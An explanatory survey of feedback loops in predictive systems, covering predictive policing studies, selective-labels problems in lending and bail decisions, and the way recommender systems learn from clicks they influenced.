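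Residents' reports weaken the loop because they do not depend on where officers go. If the Oakland urn model weights reports and crimes found on patrol equally, the first district's long-run share is about 60% by the model's formula, compared with the correct 56.7%. All these results assume that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate in every district. If residents of one district distrust the police and report less, the repair will not recover the true rates.

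### Simulated patrols on real records

The urn model helps explain an earlier result. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland. The algorithm resembles a model of earthquake aftershocks, with each recorded crime temporarily raising the predicted crime rate in the same place. For comparison, Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived, using a national health survey and a synthetic population built to match Oakland's.

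Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. This disparity came from the existing records, before any feedback.

To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. They added these extra crimes to the data for the following days. Over a simulated year, the algorithm's predictions became increasingly concentrated in the places it was already targeting. The original records were real, but the patrols and extra crimes were simulated, so the strength of the loop depends on the assumed 20%.

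One objection was that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum replied, in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that drug crime allowed a comparison with health surveys. The feedback result did not depend on those surveys, because the extra crimes officers discovered would make even representative records unrepresentative. This is a good answer for offences that officers discover on patrol, but a weaker one for burglary, which victims can report wherever officers are.

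A newer simulation suggests that the loop also arises without predictive software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot mapping, the older practice of sending officers to places with a high density of past crime. The study used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there. In half of the eight settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes.

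Patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol's algorithm, in six with maps based on the past month, and in three with maps based on a longer history. PredPol's algorithm still had the highest average accuracy in seven settings, and its patrols were usually the most even on average.

The racial bias in PredPol's algorithm tended to shift patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes. The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and assumes that patrols deter nobody, so it is better evidence about how the methods behave than about what happened in Baltimore.

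### What patrols did in the field

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map of target areas made by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. On algorithm days, the target areas had about twice as many arrests. They also had more recorded crime, and arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

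Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but random assignment makes their comparison more credible than an ordinary company study. It is still weak evidence against a feedback loop. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car thefts, so the extra arrests did not feed into its predictions. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated in the same divisions and added to the same crime records, so the trial could not show how either method alone would have affected them.

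Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, came closer to measuring the loop. A large American police force gave its officers PredPol maps marking squares 500 feet wide. In November 2019 it added two types of burglary to the crimes used in the predictions, which changed the squares on the map. The software kept computing the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers received with similar squares they did not.

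Sending a square to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares, or nearly 30%. It also raised calls about gunfire by 0.51 to 0.58 per 1,000, compared with an average of 0.486. Gunfire calls were among the software's inputs, so here patrols generated data that would attract more patrols. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to call when police are nearby, or that officers hear the shots themselves.

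But the software also used most of the serious crimes as inputs, and those fell. On these figures, a targeted square probably lost more recorded incidents than it gained, which would make the software less likely to choose it again. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the predictions. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went and did not trace the effect on later maps.

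The news organisation The Markup (2021), working with Gizmodo, analysed more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had delivered to American police forces. It found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. These were real predictions, unlike those in the Oakland study. But the differences could have come from feedback, from bias in the original records or from real differences in reported crime, and we cannot tell which from the pattern of targeting alone.

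### Loans that nobody made

A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court never finds out whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described this in 2017 as *The Selective Labels Problem*, where a "label" is the outcome a model learns to predict. This affects both training and testing, because outcomes are known only for cases that an earlier decision-maker considered safe.

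Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, compared two groups of loans from Monedo, a company that lent small sums in Spain. Of 39,579 loans it approved in the usual way, 39% went bad, meaning the customer fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of 1,967 loans it approved at random, including ones it would normally have rejected, 66% went bad.

The gap shows that Monedo's usual screening kept out many bad risks, and that the approved loans therefore poorly represent applicants as a whole. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. At a 30% acceptance rate, the two default rates imply that about 78% of rejected applicants would have defaulted. Finding this out was expensive, because the random approvals produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have.

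Kozodoi and colleagues simulated the whole loop with artificial applicants. In each of 500 rounds, a lender scored a new batch of applications, saw repayment outcomes only for those it accepted, and retrained its model on all the accepted cases so far. When they tested the model on accepted applicants, only 1.4% of the loans it approved seemed to be bad, but the figure was 21% on a fresh sample of all applicants. The first test was too easy because earlier versions of the model had already rejected most of the difficult cases.

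The model itself was also worse, with a bad rate about 6 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on everyone's repayment. The lender's choices in this simulation were ignorable, so a Bayesian with a suitable model and prior would not have needed to correct for them. But the simulated lender used a flexible model to extrapolate to kinds of applicant it had never accepted, and could not tell from its own data that the predictions were bad.

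The study's remedy for testing is to include rejected applicants. It gives each one a prior probability of default, for example from the lender's current scoring model, then draws possible outcomes many times and averages the test results. In the simulation, this cut the typical error in the estimated bad rate from 0.20 to 0.09. On the real loans, using the method to choose an acceptance rate suggested a profit gain of about 8%. A separate method that filled in likely outcomes for some rejected applicants before training recovered only about a quarter of the loss in the simulation.

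Sometimes the data contain no outcomes for a large group. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to the American online lender LendingClub from 2012, of which 53,367 became loans. LendingClub approved none of the applications with a credit score below 660, which made up about 46% of the total. Weighting by approval probability cannot help with these applicants, because their probability was zero. Any estimate of how they would have repaid has to come from the prior or from other data.

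Retraining can make a model more confident without giving it any new evidence. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only one kind of case, and every accepted case succeeds. Retraining on those successes pushes the model's single setting to the highest value allowed. The model rejects the cases that would keep this setting lower, so they never enter the data.

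### Defendants whom judges detained

Courts cannot easily release defendants at random to see what happens, but judges differ in how many people they release. Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences to test algorithms, assuming that courts assign cases to judges at random.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and has the algorithm pick the ten riskiest to detain. The analyst then compares how many of the remaining 80 missed their court date with how many of the stricter judge's 80 did. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed theirs, the algorithm chose whom to detain better than the stricter judge did.

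This works even if judges have unrecorded reasons for their decisions. But it cannot test an algorithm that would release anyone the lenient judge detained. An algorithm's most valuable suggestion might be to release somebody every judge would hold, but the court's records contain no outcome for that person.

Researchers still disagree about how to treat such cases. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five approaches on Pennsylvania bail data, including a new way to fill in missing outcomes. It also examines whether each approach is legally legitimate, since filling in an outcome means assuming how a detained person would have behaved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in lending, where tests on approved applicants misstated how accurate and fair models were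 for all applicants.

### Clicks on what the system showed

A recommender shows each user the items it predicts they will like, then learns from their clicks. If it showed items in proportion to their past clicks, it would behave like the policing urn, with places on the screen instead of patrols. Two equally appealing films could end up with audiences of very different sizes, and the one with more clicks would look better because the recommender had shown it to more people.

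A platform can correct for this more easily than a police force can, because it can log how often it showed each film and divide clicks by showings. But it still has no clicks from users who were never shown the film, and a click near the top of a list may reflect the film's position as much as the user's taste.

Chaney and colleagues simulated the loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). *T-RECS* (2021), which presents software for such simulations, describes the design. Simulated users see a list of items, know only roughly how much they would enjoy each, and choose one based partly on its place in the list. The recommender trains only once in one version, while in the other it keeps retraining on choices that its own lists have influenced.

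The feedback made users' behaviour more alike without a corresponding gain in their enjoyment of the items. It also increased the recommenders' effect on which items were popular. The users and their tastes were artificial, so the experimenters could compare choices with true preferences, which a real platform never observes directly.

Users' behaviour can become more alike even while each person tries more things, which *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) calls the "diversity paradox". Suppose ten customers each buy a different book, and a recommender then leads all ten to buy the same eleventh book. Each customer now has two books, but a single title accounts for half of all sales. A platform that measured only the variety in each customer's purchases would miss this concentration.

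A recommender mostly shows people items it predicts they will like, so it is hard to tell how much of those items' success comes from being shown. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment at Netflix that separated the effect of being shown from the titles' own appeal. Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, it showed each group more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted programmes, in place of randomly selected titles from outside that category.

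The experiment moved titles up or down at random, so it could measure how recommendations changed what people watched. Netflix used it to check a model that estimates the same effect from accidental variation in ordinary recommendations. This work does not measure how people's choices then alter the next version of the recommender.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies that later step in a field experiment with a "sleep reminder" on an online platform. The paper interprets this interruption as forced exploration that gave the recommender fresh, informative data, which let it correct mistaken beliefs about what users liked. But a reminder to sleep may also change what people want to see when they return, so a change in their choices would not by itself prove that the recommender had been wrong about them.
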